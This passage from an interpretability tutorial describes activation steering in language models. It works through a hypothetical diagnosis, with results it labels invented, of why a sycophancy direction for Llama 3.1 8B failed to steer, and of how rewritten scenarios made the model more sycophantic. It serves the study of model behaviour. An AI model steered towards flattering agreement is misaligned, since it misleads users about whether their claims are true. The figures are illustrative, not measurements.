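They chose the layer with the highest weighted sum and kept it fixed for all prompts. For each new prompt, they also found the layer where steering changed the logits most. The final method steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the prompt-specific one. On Llama 3 8B, the average gap between steering towards high and low levels of a Big Five trait was 2.64 points on a five-point scale. Using both layers gave a larger gap than using either alone.

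These measures show how much the output changes, but not whether it changes towards the trait. In Shafran and Geva's terms, they resemble capacity and leave out alignment. A random vector would also have a layer at which it changes the output most, so the rule can help to find a layer where a good direction has a strong effect, but not to check whether a direction is good.

A researcher can avoid testing all 384 candidates by starting with the mean difference at eight layers spread across the middle half of the model and at two token positions. With 20 questions and three coefficients for each of these 16 candidates, a judge would score 960 responses instead of 38,400. The best candidate then needs a single test on new questions. The researcher can use separation to decide which candidates to test first, but a strict cut-off could discard a good one, as it would have in Luikham's deception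 experiment.

### Diagnosing one failed candidate

Suppose a researcher finds a sycophancy direction for Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a logistic regression to layer 14 activations, averaged over the tokens of responses to opposed system prompts. Its AUROC on held-out questions is 1.00. Adding it at 10 per cent of the activation's length raises the judge's average sycophancy score from 10 to 11 out of 100, with a margin of 4 points either way, so the test found no effect. The table lists a series of checks in order, with invented results.

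| Check | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try more coefficients and layers | The largest rise in coherent text is 2 points | A weak push or one bad layer does not explain the failure |
| 2. Steer with 20 random directions at the same KL divergence | Changes range from −3 to +3 points | The probe direction steers no better than a random one |
| 3. Score new scenarios in another format | AUROC falls to 0.62 | Most of the separation depends on the original format |
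| 4. Steer with the mean difference instead | The score rises by 9 points | The choice of formula caused part of the failure |
| 5. Measure which words the mean difference promotes | The odds of "You're right" against "Actually" rise 1.2 times, and those of polite phrases rise 3 times | The direction mostly promotes politeness |
| 6. Rewrite the scenarios and extract again | The score rises by 34 points on new questions | The original scenarios caused most of the failure |

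The researcher varies the coefficient and the layer, trying pushes of 5 to 80 per cent of the activation's length at layers 8 to 22 with each layer's own probe direction. Running the same code with a refusal direction that is known to work would expose a programming error. If one layer had raised the sycophancy score by 30 points, the researcher could have stopped searching and confirmed that result on new questions.

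**Random directions.** The coefficients are useful as well as the scores. If the probe direction needs about the same coefficient as a random direction to reach the chosen KL divergence, it has no unusual influence on the output. If it needed only a quarter of that coefficient, it would be changing something other than sycophancy, and reading the steered answers might show what.

**New-format scenarios.** The new scenarios have no system prompts, and the researcher sorts the model's answers by whether they flatter the user. They should cover the same form of sycophancy as the originals. With 100 examples per class, a useless direction would have an AUROC of about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.04, so an AUROC of 0.62 suggests that the direction still contains some information about the trait. An AUROC of 0.98 would have suggested that the test failed because of how later layers use the direction,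 rather than because of the change in format.

The researcher tests the mean difference at the same layer and the same KL divergence, so that only the formula changes. The score rises by 9 points, which is more than with the random directions but still small. If it had risen by 35 points, the probe would have been the main problem, and the researcher would not have needed to rewrite the scenarios. If it had not risen at all, the scenarios, the layer and the token position would have remained possible causes.

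**Output alignment.** The logit lens may not show the effect of a direction at layer 14, even if later layers can use it. The researcher therefore adds a small amount of the direction at that layer, runs the rest of the model, and compares how the probabilities of different openings change in replies to a user's false claim. Here, adding the direction mainly makes polite phrases more likely. If it had instead tripled the odds of "You're right" without changing the answers, that opening would probably have been too unlikely to begin with for the increase to matter, and the next step would have been to test questions on which the model is closer to agreeing.

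The original trait prompts asked the model to please the user, while the contrasting prompts asked only for accuracy, so the two sets differed in courtesy as well as sycophancy. In the rewritten scenarios, both sets ask for a courteous tone, and the researcher keeps only responses that clearly endorse or correct a false claim. The 34-point rise shows that a fixed vector can make this model more sycophantic. Because the prompt wording and the response filtering changed together, the result does not show which change mattered more.

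If the new direction had also failed, the researcher could conclude only that these mean differences do not steer sycophancy at the layers, positions and coefficients tested. The researcher would next extract separate directions for praise and for giving in, or optimise a vector directly for its effect on the answers. If an optimised vector worked, the researcher would know that the model can be steered towards sycophancy and that the extraction was at fault.
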